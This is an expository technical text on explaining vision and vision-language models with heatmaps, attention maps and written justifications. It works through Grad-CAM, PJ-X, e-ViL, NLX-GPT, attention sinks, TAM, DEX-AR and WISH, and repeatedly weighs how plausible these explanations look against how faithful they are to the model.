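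Because the calculation starts from a particular score, Grad-CAM can give different maps for "cat" and "dog", or for individual words of a caption. It needs only one run of the network and part of a run backwards. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods. Most of the methods keep the weighted sum but compute the importances differently. One reason is that a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. If the network is very sure of its answer, a slightly weaker response to the sausage may not change the score, so the gradient can be close to zero even though the answer depends on the sausage. Score-CAM avoids gradients by masking the image with each feature map in turn and recording the answer's score, which takes many more runs.

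### Gradient-weighted attention

In transformers, gradients can also correct the attention weights themselves. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined them with a second measure of relevance that their method passed back through every layer. A simpler version followed in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, which also covers models that take both images and text. For each layer it computes

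$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

Here $A$ is the table of one head's attention weights, and $\nabla A$ is the table of gradients of the chosen answer's score with respect to those weights. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry, the plus sign means replacing negative results with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ means averaging over the heads.

Suppose two heads each give a patch a weight of 0.6, but the gradient is 0.5 in one head and −0.5 in the other. Averaging the weights gives 0.6. Gradient weighting multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives 0.3 and −0.3, then sets the negative product to 0, so the average is 0.15. A third head with a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of zero would add nothing, since its weight did not affect the answer.

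The gradient also accounts for the value vectors, which rollout ignores. In the four-patch example, suppose the summary itself is the answer's score. The gradient for each patch's weight is then the patch's value, which is 0.1 for the first patch and 2 for the second. Multiplying these gradients by the weights gives 0.061 and 0.449, exactly what the patches contributed, so the second patch appears brighter. In a real network, the score is not a linear function of the summary, so the match is only approximate.

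To combine the layers, the method starts with $R = I$ and updates it at each layer, from the input upwards:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$, so it works like rollout with more informative weights. This rule is enough for a model that processes image patches and words as one sequence. Networks that keep the two in separate streams need additional rules for where the streams exchange information. To draw the map for a classifier, one takes the row for the extra position, keeps the entries for the image patches, arranges them in their original grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

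Like Grad-CAM, the method gives a different map for each answer. Chefer and colleagues showed this for the 2020 version with photographs of two objects, where the map highlighted whichever object they asked about. The method requires an extra backward pass through the network and full access to its internal values, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely give.

### What a heatmap cannot express

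Researchers disagree about how closely any of these maps match what a model used. Even a map that marked exactly the right regions, each with the right brightness, would leave out much of what an explanation should contain.

A map shows where the evidence was but not which property of it mattered, which is why the highlighted bird's wing needed a text about its pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without making clear why the network classified it as a "tiger cat". They added a second, finer map that brought out the stripes, but a viewer still has to guess whether the stripes' pattern or colour affected the classification. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, points out that saliency maps usually do not highlight general attributes of a picture, such as its image quality, because these do not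 belong to particular pixels. The maps might lead people to underestimate the importance of such attributes.

People can struggle to read a map even when they only need to know which part of the picture mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people looked at saliency maps for pictures with a caption printed in them and judged whether the caption or the rest of the picture mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

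The usual heatmap also cannot show that a region counted against the answer. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the lettuce can have a high weight whether it made "no" more or less likely. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention compute signed values but discard the negative ones. A second colour could show them, but one colour per region would still hide a case where the lettuce's freshness counted for an answer and its small amount counted against it.

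An attention map cannot show how the network combined the regions it highlights. For the question "Do these socks match?", a good map highlights both socks whether the answer is yes or no, because the answer depends on comparing them. Similarly, suppose two networks judge from a photograph whether it is safe to cross a road. The first answers "yes" only if the light is green and the road is empty, while the second answers "yes" if either condition is met. Given a photograph with a green light and an empty road, both answer "yes", and both maps could highlight the light and the road equally. If a car then appears while the light is still green, only the first network changes its answer.

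## The first models to justify in words and point to the evidence

By 2016, some networks could explain their answers in words and others could produce attention maps, but none did both for the same answer. Park and colleagues built one that did and named it PJ-X, short for "Pointing and Justification Explanation". It is the system that explained the hot dog photograph. The 2018 version of their paper used more data and revised tests, and a few of its results differ from those in the 2016 version.

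### Collecting human reasons and outlines

Hendricks and colleagues had only descriptions of birds to train on, so Park and colleagues collected explanations. Their first dataset, VQA-X, has 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 photographs, with 41,817 explanations. They left out questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because it is hard to explain why something looks yellow. They favoured questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine.

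VQA-X also includes 6,800 *complementary pairs*, in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. The two healthy-meal photographs are an example. A system that had memorised one reason per question would give the same reason for both.

Crowd workers saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, then completed a clause beginning with "because". For "Can these people arrest someone?", one worker wrote that they were Vancouver police, as a banner on their motorcycles showed. Most training questions have one explanation, and each validation and test question has three. The explanations average under nine words.

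The second dataset, ACT-X, covers 397 activities, such as juggling and mowing a lawn. It has 18,030 still images from YouTube videos, with three explanations for each, or 54,090 in all. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and avoiding the name of the activity. An existing description of one juggler mentioned his black shirt, blue jeans and a glowing ball, whereas the new explanation was that he held two balls in one hand while another was in the air above the other hand.

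Other workers outlined the objects or regions that best justified the answer. Park and colleagues collected 6,000 of these outlines for each dataset, three per image, and merged the three into a heatmap. An earlier dataset, VQA-HAT, had recorded which parts of a blurred photograph people uncovered to answer a question. Someone looking for the name of a restaurant might uncover several other buildings first, so those records also include regions that don't support the answer.

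The workers knew nothing about PJ-X. They justified the correct answer to a question, and their sentences and outlines show what people consider good evidence for that answer.

### How PJ-X produces an answer, a map and a sentence

PJ-X consists of an answering network and an explanation network. The answering network starts with the 14-by-14 grid computed from the photograph, where each cell $i$ holds a list of numbers $v_i$. A recurrent network turns the question into another list, $q$. The answering network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so an entry stays large only if neither list has a value near zero there. If a cell held (3, 0, 2) and the question (1, 5, 0), the product would be (3, 0, 0).

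The network then evens out the sizes of the products and passes them through two small layers, which give each cell a score. Softmax turns the scores into an attention map, which this section calls the *answering map*:

$$\alpha^{A}_i = \text{softmax}_i\big(g_A(v_i \odot q)\big)$$

Here $g_A$ stands for all the steps between the product and the score. The network adds up the cells using these weights, combines the sum with the question again and picks the highest-scoring answer.

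The explanation network receives the image, the question and the chosen answer, which it converts into a list $a$. From these it computes a separate *explanation map*:

$$\alpha^{X}_i = \text{softmax}_i\big(g_X(v_i \odot q \odot a)\big)$$

Because the formula includes the answer, the map for "yes" can differ from the map for "no", even for the same photograph and question. The network uses the map to sum up the image and combines the result with the question and the answer:

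$$f = \Big(\sum_i \alpha^{X}_i v_i\Big) \odot q \odot a$$

Another recurrent network writes the sentence from $f$, one word at a time. (These formulas leave out the learned conversions between lists.) PJ-X computes one explanation map for the whole sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues' captioning network computed a new map for every word. PJ-X's map therefore cannot show which region goes with which word.

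The answering map $\alpha^A$ does not appear in either formula for the explanation. It can affect the sentence and the explanation map only by changing the answer. Suppose the answering network put nearly all its attention weight on the paper tray under the hot dog and answered "no". The explanation network would receive the word "no" and the full grid, but no record of the weight on the tray, and could put its own attention weight on the hot dog.

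Activity recognition works the same way, except that there is no question, so every entry of $q$ is set to 1 and the multiplication changes nothing.

The team did not directly supervise any of the maps. They used the outlines only for testing, and training adjusted the explanation map only to bring the generated sentences closer to the human ones. For VQA, they first trained the answering network on a much larger set of questions without explanations, then either kept it fixed or adjusted it further while training the explanation network. For activities, they trained both networks together.

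The 2016 version showed users both maps. For a photograph of a skier, the answering map highlighted the skis and legs, while the explanation map highlighted other evidence, consistent with the written explanation, which also mentioned the surroundings. The 2018 version presented only the explanation map as the system's "pointing" and used the answering map as a baseline.

### Measuring similarity to human explanations

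Park and colleagues scored the sentences with five standard measures of similarity to human text. BLEU-4, for example, counts the sequences of up to four words that two sentences share, and CIDEr gives more credit for shared phrases that are rare in the rest of the data. Such measures can give low scores to good reasons that the human writers did not think of. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" A big smile and a goal by her team are both good reasons to answer "yes", but sentences about them share hardly any words.

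The team therefore also had three human judges compare each generated sentence with a human-written one, without knowing which was which, for 1,000 correctly answered test examples from each dataset. The score is the percentage of examples in which at least two judges found the generated sentence as good as or better than the human one. Since ties count in the system's favour, sentences of human quality should score more than 50%.

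The team used two measures to compare a map with the human outlines. For *rank correlation*, they reduced both to a 14-by-14 grid and ranked the cells in each by brightness. The score is 1 if the two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

*Earth mover's distance* treats brightness as earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one heatmap into the other:

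$$\text{EMD} = \min_{m} \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the amount of weight moved from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Suppose an image had only four cells in a row and people outlined the first. The distance would be 1 for a map with all its weight on the second cell and 3 for a map with all its weight on the fourth. The rank correlation would be −0.33 for both maps, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the cells are.

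### Results for the sentences and the maps

The judges preferred the full system's sentences to those of two reduced versions. One had learned from descriptions instead of explanations, and the other had no explanation map and wrote from the image as a whole.

| System | At least as good as human text, VQA-X | At least as good as human text, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% |
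| Trained on explanations, no explanation map | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| Full PJ-X | 45.1% | 38.2% |

Adding the map nearly doubled the score on activities. The gain on VQA-X was smaller, and there was none in the 2016 version, where judges who compared sentences for 250 images gave the system 33.6% with the explanation map and 34.4% without it. The evidence that attention improves the text is therefore good for activities but weaker for questions.

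In this comparison, the explanation network received the correct answer. When it received the answering network's prediction instead, its CIDEr score fell from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X and from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X. Presumably PJ-X often chose the wrong activity out of 397 and then justified it, while the human sentences justified the right one. Park and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the explanations are consistent with the predictions.

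Some of the sentences needed little reasoning about the photograph. In 2016, Park and colleagues found that 29.7% of the sentences generated for the VQA-X validation set were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. They suspected this was because each training question had only one explanation. A copied sentence can be correct, but it is weak evidence that the network worked out the reason from the image. *e-ViL* adds that many human explanations in VQA-X are easy to guess from the answer alone. For example, someone told only that the answer is "surfing" could write that the person is riding a wave.

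The explanation map matched the outlines better than the answering map did on both measures and both datasets. The table also includes two maps that don't depend on the image.

| Map | Distance, VQA-X (lower is better) | Distance, ACT-X (lower is better) | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random point | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same weight everywhere | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
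| Answering map | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Explanation map | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The network had thus learned something from the sentences about where people see the evidence, even though it had never trained on an outline. To write that someone is pushing a lawn mower over a lawn, for example, it helps to give weight to the mower and the lawn, and people asked for evidence are likely to outline the same things.

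The answering map for activities, which the network used to choose the activity, matched the outlines surprisingly poorly. Its rank correlation with them was close to zero, and by earth mover's distance it was further from them than a map with the same weight everywhere.

### Guessing whether the system was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people spot the system's mistakes. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the system's answer. They had to guess whether the system was right, which it was in half the cases.

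| Explanation shown | Correct guesses, VQA-X | Correct guesses, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From the system trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text only, from the system without an explanation map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and map from full PJ-X | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Text alone accounted for 25 of the 29 percentage points gained on ACT-X, but only 4 of the 12.5 gained on VQA-X. The rest of the gain may not all come from seeing the map, because the text-only explanations came from a separate system that wrote worse sentences, and no group saw only PJ-X's map or only its sentences.

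The test is easier than it sounds, because an explanation can reveal the system's answer. In an example from the 2016 version, the question is "Should we stop?" and the correct answer is "yes". PJ-X answered "no" and wrote "Because the light is green". Anyone who knows the correct answer can tell from this sentence that the system got it wrong, without learning why. People who use such a system in practice do not have the correct answer. The higher scores show that the explanations fitted the system's answers, which training had encouraged, and that this can expose an error to someone who already knows the correct answer.

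Park and colleagues suggested that the model had mistaken a red light for a green one. It may have, but its written explanation is poor evidence of this. The explanation network had received the question and the answer "no", and most people would justify that answer by citing a green light. It could have generated the same explanation if the answering network had produced "no" for some other reason.

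### The most human-looking map did not produce the answer

Park and colleagues knew that the written part of an explanation might not reflect the decision. In 2016 they described the text as justification and relied on the maps for introspection. By comparing the map for the answer with the map for the explanation, a user could see whether the system used the same regions for both. On VQA-X, the rank correlation between the maps was 0.46, which they called high alignment. But with that correlation, the maps could still differ greatly on the particular photograph a user was looking at.

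In a short 2017 version of the paper, Park and colleagues write that answering maps can help people understand and debug a model, but are not necessarily the best way to show evidence that agrees with human justifications. The system published in 2018 uses the explanation map instead to point to the evidence.

Suppose an answering network recognised kayaking from the water around the boat. An accurate map of its evidence would highlight the water, but people would outline the kayak and the paddle, so the map would score poorly on similarity to human outlines. An explanation map that highlighted the paddle would score well, even if the paddle had played no part in the answer. The score measures plausibility, so choosing the map with the best score can mean discarding the more faithful one.

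The same applies to the sentences, since both the automatic measures and the judges compared them with human text. None of these scores measures whether changing the evidence named in an explanation would change the answer. The answering map's low scores do not prove that it was faithful either, because an attention weight only partly determines a region's contribution. But the answering map was at least part of the calculation that produced the answer, while the explanation map was computed afterward.

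Even so, Park and colleagues gave good examples of why a user might want both forms. When asked whether a man on a surfboard was leaning forward, PJ-X wrote that he was riding a wave, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The map showed his posture. When PJ-X was asked whether it was cloudy, the map highlighted patches of sky, which could have supported either answer, but the written explanation described the sky as clear blue.

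### Successors

Some of the next systems tied explanations more closely to the network being explained. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that PJ-X's justifications did not follow the system's actual processing. Their explanation network received image features that the answering network had weighted. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, had the explanation network share or imitate the attention map of the network that controlled the car.

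Such systems were difficult to compare because each team had asked its human judges different questions. *e-ViL* introduced a common test in 2021. Raters first answered the question about the image, and the team discarded their ratings if they answered incorrectly. They then said whether an explanation justified the answer, with "yes" counting as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Three raters scored each explanation alongside a human explanation of the same answer, without knowing which was which.

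The benchmark combined VQA-X with two other datasets. One, VCR, contains questions about film scenes that require common sense. The other, e-SNLI-VE, was new and had more than 430,000 examples. To make it, the team merged the explanations from e-SNLI with SNLI-VE, an earlier dataset that used the same sentence pairs but replaced the first sentence of each with the photograph it described. This had caused labelling errors, because a photograph shows more than a caption mentions. Readers of a caption about a couple getting married can't tell whether the couple are inside a church, but the photograph may show them outdoors. In a sample of 535 examples, 39% of the "neutral" labels were wrong. The team had people relabel the validation and test sets and filtered the training set automatically, which left an error rate of 24% among the neutral labels in the sample.

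Kayser, Camburu and colleagues also built a model, e-UG. It used a pretrained network, UNITER, to process the image and question together, and passed the result to GPT-2, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The ratings below are out of 100 and cover only explanations of correct answers.

| Source of the explanation | VQA-X | Average of the three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.2 |
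| Wu and Mooney's model | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| RVT, which used GPT-2 with little image information | 67.1 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| Human writers | 84.5 | 79.3 |

RVT scored higher on average than both PJ-X and Wu and Mooney's model while using little information from the image, because GPT-2 was good at writing convincing reasons. The measure can therefore reward explanations that draw little on the image. Raters did notice some of the invention, marking 25% of PJ-X's explanations and 20% of RVT's as untrue to the image, compared with 16% of e-UG's.

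Another limitation is that the benchmark leaves out wrong answers, on the assumption that their explanations are always wrong too. It therefore gives no information about the cases in which a user most needs a warning.

*e-ViL* also compared the automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. Across all three datasets, the best measure had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. The highest correlation was 0.44 on VQA-X and 0.14 on the film questions. The automatic scores that Park and colleagues reported are therefore a rough guide even to plausibility. *e-ViL* rated only sentences, not maps, and left faithfulness to later work.

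PJ-X and e-UG each used one component to answer and another to explain. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) combined both tasks in one language model. A small version of GPT-2 takes features from a fixed image encoder and writes the answer and the reason as a single sentence, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". The researchers first trained the language model on captions, to teach it how words relate to images, and then on explanations.

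NLX-GPT was about 15 times faster than e-UG and answered more VQA-X questions correctly (83.1% against 80.5%). Its explanations scored 83.2 under the *e-ViL* procedure, close to the 84.5 that different raters gave human explanations in the original study. On ACT-X, judges using Park and colleagues' procedure found 89.0% of its sentences at least as good as human ones, compared with 38.2% for PJ-X. On e-SNLI-VE, however, it scored 67.4, slightly below e-UG's 68.9.

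Sammani and colleagues call NLX-GPT faithful because the same process produces the answer and the explanation. This connects the two more closely than in PJ-X, where a separate network generated an explanation for an answer it received. But NLX-GPT still writes the answer first, and the shared process does not guarantee that both are based on the same evidence.

The NLX-GPT paper also proposed two tests that need no human raters. In one, a separate language model predicts the answer from the question and the explanation. On VQA-X, it was correct 77.8% of the time with NLX-GPT's explanations and 86.4% with human ones. This tests whether the explanation fits the answer, but a rationalisation would also fit.

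The other test checks for stock phrases. It pairs one question, such as "is this a healthy meal?", with several images that match it and measures how similar the model's explanations are. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average was about 47 for VQA-X and 66 for e-SNLI-VE. High similarity suggests that the model relies on habits learned from the text, although similar explanations can be correct for similar images. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) later trained one such model for all the explanation tasks, adding two datasets totaling 267,000 examples.

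Removing colour from the input images showed how little the models' fluent explanations depended on what the models had received. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave PJ-X, NLX-GPT and a version of Uni-NLX greyscale images, and selected questions that the models answered wrongly without colour. Given a greyscale image of a summer scene, NLX-GPT answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The people who judged the answers saw the images in colour, and those who also saw explanations rated the models as more competent than did those who saw only the answers.

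## Words and maps in current vision-language models

PJ-X needed one network to answer and another to explain, and NLX-GPT learned to give reasons from human explanations. A current vision-language model (VLM) can answer and explain without special training. A user can ask it whether the meal in a photograph is healthy, then ask why, then ask it to mark the unhealthy part, and the same model writes every reply. PJ-X computed one grid of weights for each explanation, which could be shown to the user as a map, whereas a VLM computes thousands of grids for every word, and most of them are useless as explanations.

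### One sequence of patches and words

A model such as LLaVA converts each image patch into the same format as a word piece and places the patches before the question. Suppose the hot dog photograph becomes 576 patches, and the instructions and question add 40 word pieces. The model computes the first piece of its answer from the last of these 616 positions. That position has a row of 616 attention weights in every head of every layer. The 576 weights on the patches, arranged in a 24-by-24 grid, form a map for the first piece of the answer. The model then adds this piece to the sequence and repeats the calculation from position 617, so the second piece gets its own map.

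Xu and colleagues' captioning network produced one attention map per word. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 attention heads, each of which produces a map for every word piece, so a sentence of 20 word pieces comes with more than 20,000 maps.

In LLaVA, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the numbers for the patches are the same whatever the user asks, and the question affects only how later positions draw on them. In PaliGemma, by contrast, the patches and the prompt can draw on each other, according to *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026).

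When every word has its own map, it is easy to look at the wrong one. Suppose the model replies "No, because it contains a hot dog". The map for "hot dog" relates to why the model wrote those two words. It could highlight the sausage accurately even if the "No" had depended on the paper tray, so the map for "No" is a better place to start looking for the evidence behind the answer.

### Attention sinks

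Many of these maps have bright patches that are unrelated to the word. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that these patches stayed in the same places from word to word. In one photograph, the maps for "knife" and "cup" highlighted the same irrelevant patches. Such patches mostly lay in the background. Language models similarly give large weights to full stops and to the marker that opens a text. Researchers call such positions *attention sinks*.

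Kang and colleagues wanted to identify sinks without judging by eye, so they examined the list of numbers that represents each patch inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two particular entries in the list were enormous for the sinks and ordinary for the relevant patches. The team measured this with

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

where $x$ is the list, $n$ is its length and $D$ contains the two entries. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, and a patch counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. The same two entries are enormous for the opening marker in LLaMA-2, the language model underneath LLaVA-1.5-7B. The VLM therefore seems to have inherited its sinks from a model that had only ever processed text.

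The team then blocked the words from drawing on the sink patches. This barely changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches reduced it significantly. The sinks' weighted vectors were also short, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for punctuation in BERT. So a bright patch of wall or sky in a raw attention map is often no evidence that the model used that patch.

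The weight on sinks may still serve a purpose. When Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other patches, but only in heads that already concentrated on relevant parts of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the VizWiz question set rose from 50.0 to 53.7. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce responses. The sinks probably take up weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere.

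### The few heads that locate objects

Removing the sinks would still leave the problem of which heads to use, since averaging the maps from all the heads in a VLM gives a sparse and noisy map. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that a handful of heads, which they call *localisation heads*, consistently highlight the object that a phrase describes.

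They looked for heads with two properties. A head had to put a substantial share of its weight on the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which ruled out most of them. Its map also had to be compact. To measure this, the team marked every patch with above-average weight, grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters, and computed the *spatial entropy*

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster $i$. A map with a single cluster has an entropy of 0, while a map with four equal clusters has an entropy of about 1.39. For 1,000 pairs of images and phrases, the team recorded the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and then ranked the heads by how often they appeared.

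Three heads were enough to locate objects well. The team smoothed the heads' attention maps, added them together, kept the brightest area and drew a box around it. On RefCOCO, a test in which a phrase picks out one object in a photograph, 86.5% of the boxes from LLaVA-1.5-7B overlapped the correct box enough to count as correct. Shikra, a model of the same size trained to write box coordinates, scored 87.0%. Five heads gave worse results than three.

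Using the same two properties to choose heads separately for each image also lowered the score, from 87.2% to 67.4% with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. On a single photograph, a head's attention can form a neat blob that is unrelated to the phrase.

Localisation heads can help explain mistakes. When asked for the banana "third from right", the larger LLaVA-1.5 picked the wrong one, and the map from one of these heads covered both the third and the fourth bananas. But Kang and colleagues selected the heads because their maps were compact, and tested them by comparing the maps with objects that people had marked. This shows that the model contains information about where things are, but not that its answers depend on these particular heads.

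### TAM and DEX-AR

Two recent methods build a map for each word without relying on the raw attention weights. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TAM, which computes how strongly the numbers for each patch in the last layer favour a given word. This alone gives messy maps, because words that occur together light up the same patches. When a model had written "plate" and then "fork", the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate.

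TAM therefore subtracts a blend of the maps for earlier words, weighted by each word's relevance to the current one. Suppose the map for "fork" has a value of 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the only relevant earlier map, for "plate", has 0 on the fork and 5 on the plate. TAM multiplies the earlier map by the number that brings it closest to the current map, here 0.6, and subtracts the result. This leaves 4 on the fork and 0 on the plate. A filter then removes isolated bright spots.

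The result is easier to read, but the subtraction could remove real evidence. If the model recognised a blurry fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the plate belongs in the explanation. Li and colleagues evaluated TAM by plausibility, comparing its maps with outlines of the objects. They argue that tests that alter the image are unsuitable because the model may then write a different sentence.

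For each word and layer, DEX-AR uses gradients to compute how much the word's score would rise if a head put slightly more weight on each patch. This deals with sinks, since extra weight on a sink hardly changes the score. It then compares each head's largest gradient on the image with its largest gradient on the text. It weights the head in proportion to the difference, or ignores it if the text gradient is larger. Bousselham and colleagues use the largest gradient instead of the average so that a small tennis ball can count as much as a large sky.

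DEX-AR uses a similar comparison to weight whole words when it merges the word maps into one map for the sentence. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", "woman", "floral" and "dress" should count for more than "the" and "is". On sentences made of object names joined by stock phrases, these two kinds of weighting raised the share of the map's brightness in the right places from 45% to 95%.

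### How WISH chooses its heads

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH* ("Word-Informed Selection of Heads"), object that neither TAM nor DEX-AR selects heads by how much they contribute to the word. TAM considers only the last layer, and DEX-AR uses a rule of thumb that compares image and text gradients. WISH estimates what would happen to the word if a head could no longer use the image.

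One example is the word "sheep" in a caption by LLaVA-1.5. WISH first needs a score for "sheep" at every layer, but the model produces one only at the end. WISH gets the earlier scores by applying the model's final output step to the numbers from earlier layers, a technique known as the *logit lens*.

The direct way to measure a head's importance would be to block its view of the image, run the calculation again and see how far the score for "sheep" falls. That would take 1,024 extra calculations for each word, so WISH estimates the fall from gradients. Let $A_j$ be the head's weight on position $j$, and let $G_j$ be the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average gradient over all positions, patches and words alike, weighted by $A_j$. The head's score is

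$$s = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

where $R$ contains only the patches with an above-average gradient, which are the ones that count in favour of the word.

Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its weight to a patch on the sheep, 0.2 to a patch on the grass and 0.5 to the text so far, and the gradients for these are 2, 0 and 0.4. The weighted average gradient is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

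| Position | Weight | Gradient | Weight × (gradient − 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the sheep | 0.3 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Patch on the grass | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Text so far | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 |

Only the sheep patch is in $R$, so the head's score is 0.36 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.51. The formula subtracts the average and divides by 0.7 because, when the head cannot attend to the sheep patch, softmax spreads that patch's 0.3 weight over the grass and the text, which partly makes up for the loss.

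WISH then sorts all 1,024 heads by score. Typically a few heads score highly and the rest form a long, flat tail, so WISH keeps only the heads before the bend in the curve. The number kept varies by word, and for "sheep" it was 71.

To draw the map, WISH takes each selected head's gradients on the patches and sets the negative ones to zero. It then replaces each value with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it, which removes any single bright patch among dark neighbours. Finally, it combines the 71 maps by taking a weighted median at each patch, giving higher-ranked heads more weight. Using a median keeps one head with extreme values from dominating the result.

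The estimates ranked the heads in almost the same order as blocking each head in turn, with a typical rank correlation of at least 0.999 in all six open models tested. Wahba and colleagues also blocked all the selected heads together and measured the effect on the model's final output. The probability of an object word in a caption of a COCO photograph typically fell to between 17% and 59% of its former value, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by about 4% at most.

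The team repeated the test with other ways of choosing heads. DEX-AR's weighting produced about two-thirds of WISH's effect. Choosing heads by how much weight they put on the image, how compact their maps were or how well they matched human outlines of the object produced at most 37%. So the heads with the most sensible-looking maps are mostly not the ones that matter most for the word. The comparison somewhat favours WISH, which chooses heads by estimating the effect of this kind of blocking.

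It is also a test of the heads, and the finished map could still mislead readers about which patches the heads relied on. In tests that altered parts of the image instead, WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons.

### The map for "a" can show what comes next

The map for a word like "a" can highlight an object, even though nothing in a photograph looks like an "a". When a model wrote a caption about a woman in a green vest who "leads a horse", WISH's map for the opening "A" highlighted the woman, and its map for the "a" before "horse" highlighted the horse. In each case, the model had not yet written the noun. Wahba and colleagues call this *look-ahead grounding*. TAM's evaluation, by contrast, counts any highlight for "is", "and" or "the" as an error.

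One test of whether the highlights mattered was to cover the area marked for a small word, such as a preposition or a number (the "Three" in "Three children"), and measure how much less likely the following noun became. This drop was compared with the drop from covering the areas marked for other small words in the same caption. If every small word had the same map, the difference would be zero. Averaged over 2,984 nouns and six models, the difference was positive for all seven mapping methods and largest for WISH (0.52, against 0.35 for the next best).

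The effect broadly makes sense, because a model about to write "a horse" has to choose "a" over "two" or "the", and that choice depends on what comes next. But the effect is modest on average. WISH's maps for small words overlapped the coming object only 2.7 percentage points more than they overlapped the other objects in the caption.

Even so, the finding complicates the use of word maps as explanations. The model may pick up some of the evidence for "horse" while writing "a", then use that earlier position instead of the photograph when it writes "horse". The map for "horse" alone could then understate how much the image contributed. TAM's maps for words like "a" were nearly empty, so a method's maps can look cleaner because they leave out information the model used.

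### Points, boxes and crops

A VLM can also point to part of an image without anyone examining the model's internals. It can write two numbers for a point or four for the corners of a box, and ordinary software draws the mark. Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini Robotics ER models, shows how to have a model detect objects, read instruments and label parts of a picture. The developer describes the format for the coordinates, and the model can write and run short programs to zoom in or draw on the image.

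A box like this resembles the bright area of an attention map, but it is a different kind of evidence because the model generates the box as output, just as it generates a sentence. An attention map shows numbers that the model computed while producing some other output. If a model answers "no" and then draws a box around the hot dog, the box is a justification after the fact, as a sentence about the hot dog would be.

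Boxes are practical because anyone can check whether a box contains what its label says, and users of a commercial model can ask for one, whereas TAM, DEX-AR and WISH all need access to the model's internal numbers. But a box can leave out useful information. In the banana example, a single box would have marked one banana without showing that an attention head had also highlighted its neighbour.

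Crops can be better evidence than boxes, because a model can make them before it answers. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate a picture as part of their chain of thought. In one example, a user asks what is written in a notebook. The model zooms in, finds that the writing is upside down, rotates it, crops the relevant part and reads "4th February – finish roadmap". ChatGPT no longer offers either model, but the technique has spread. Google's Gemini has a similar loop, which InfoQ (2026) describes as "think -> act -> observe". The model plans, runs code that changes the image, and adds the new image to its input before it continues. Google reports that this improves accuracy by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks.

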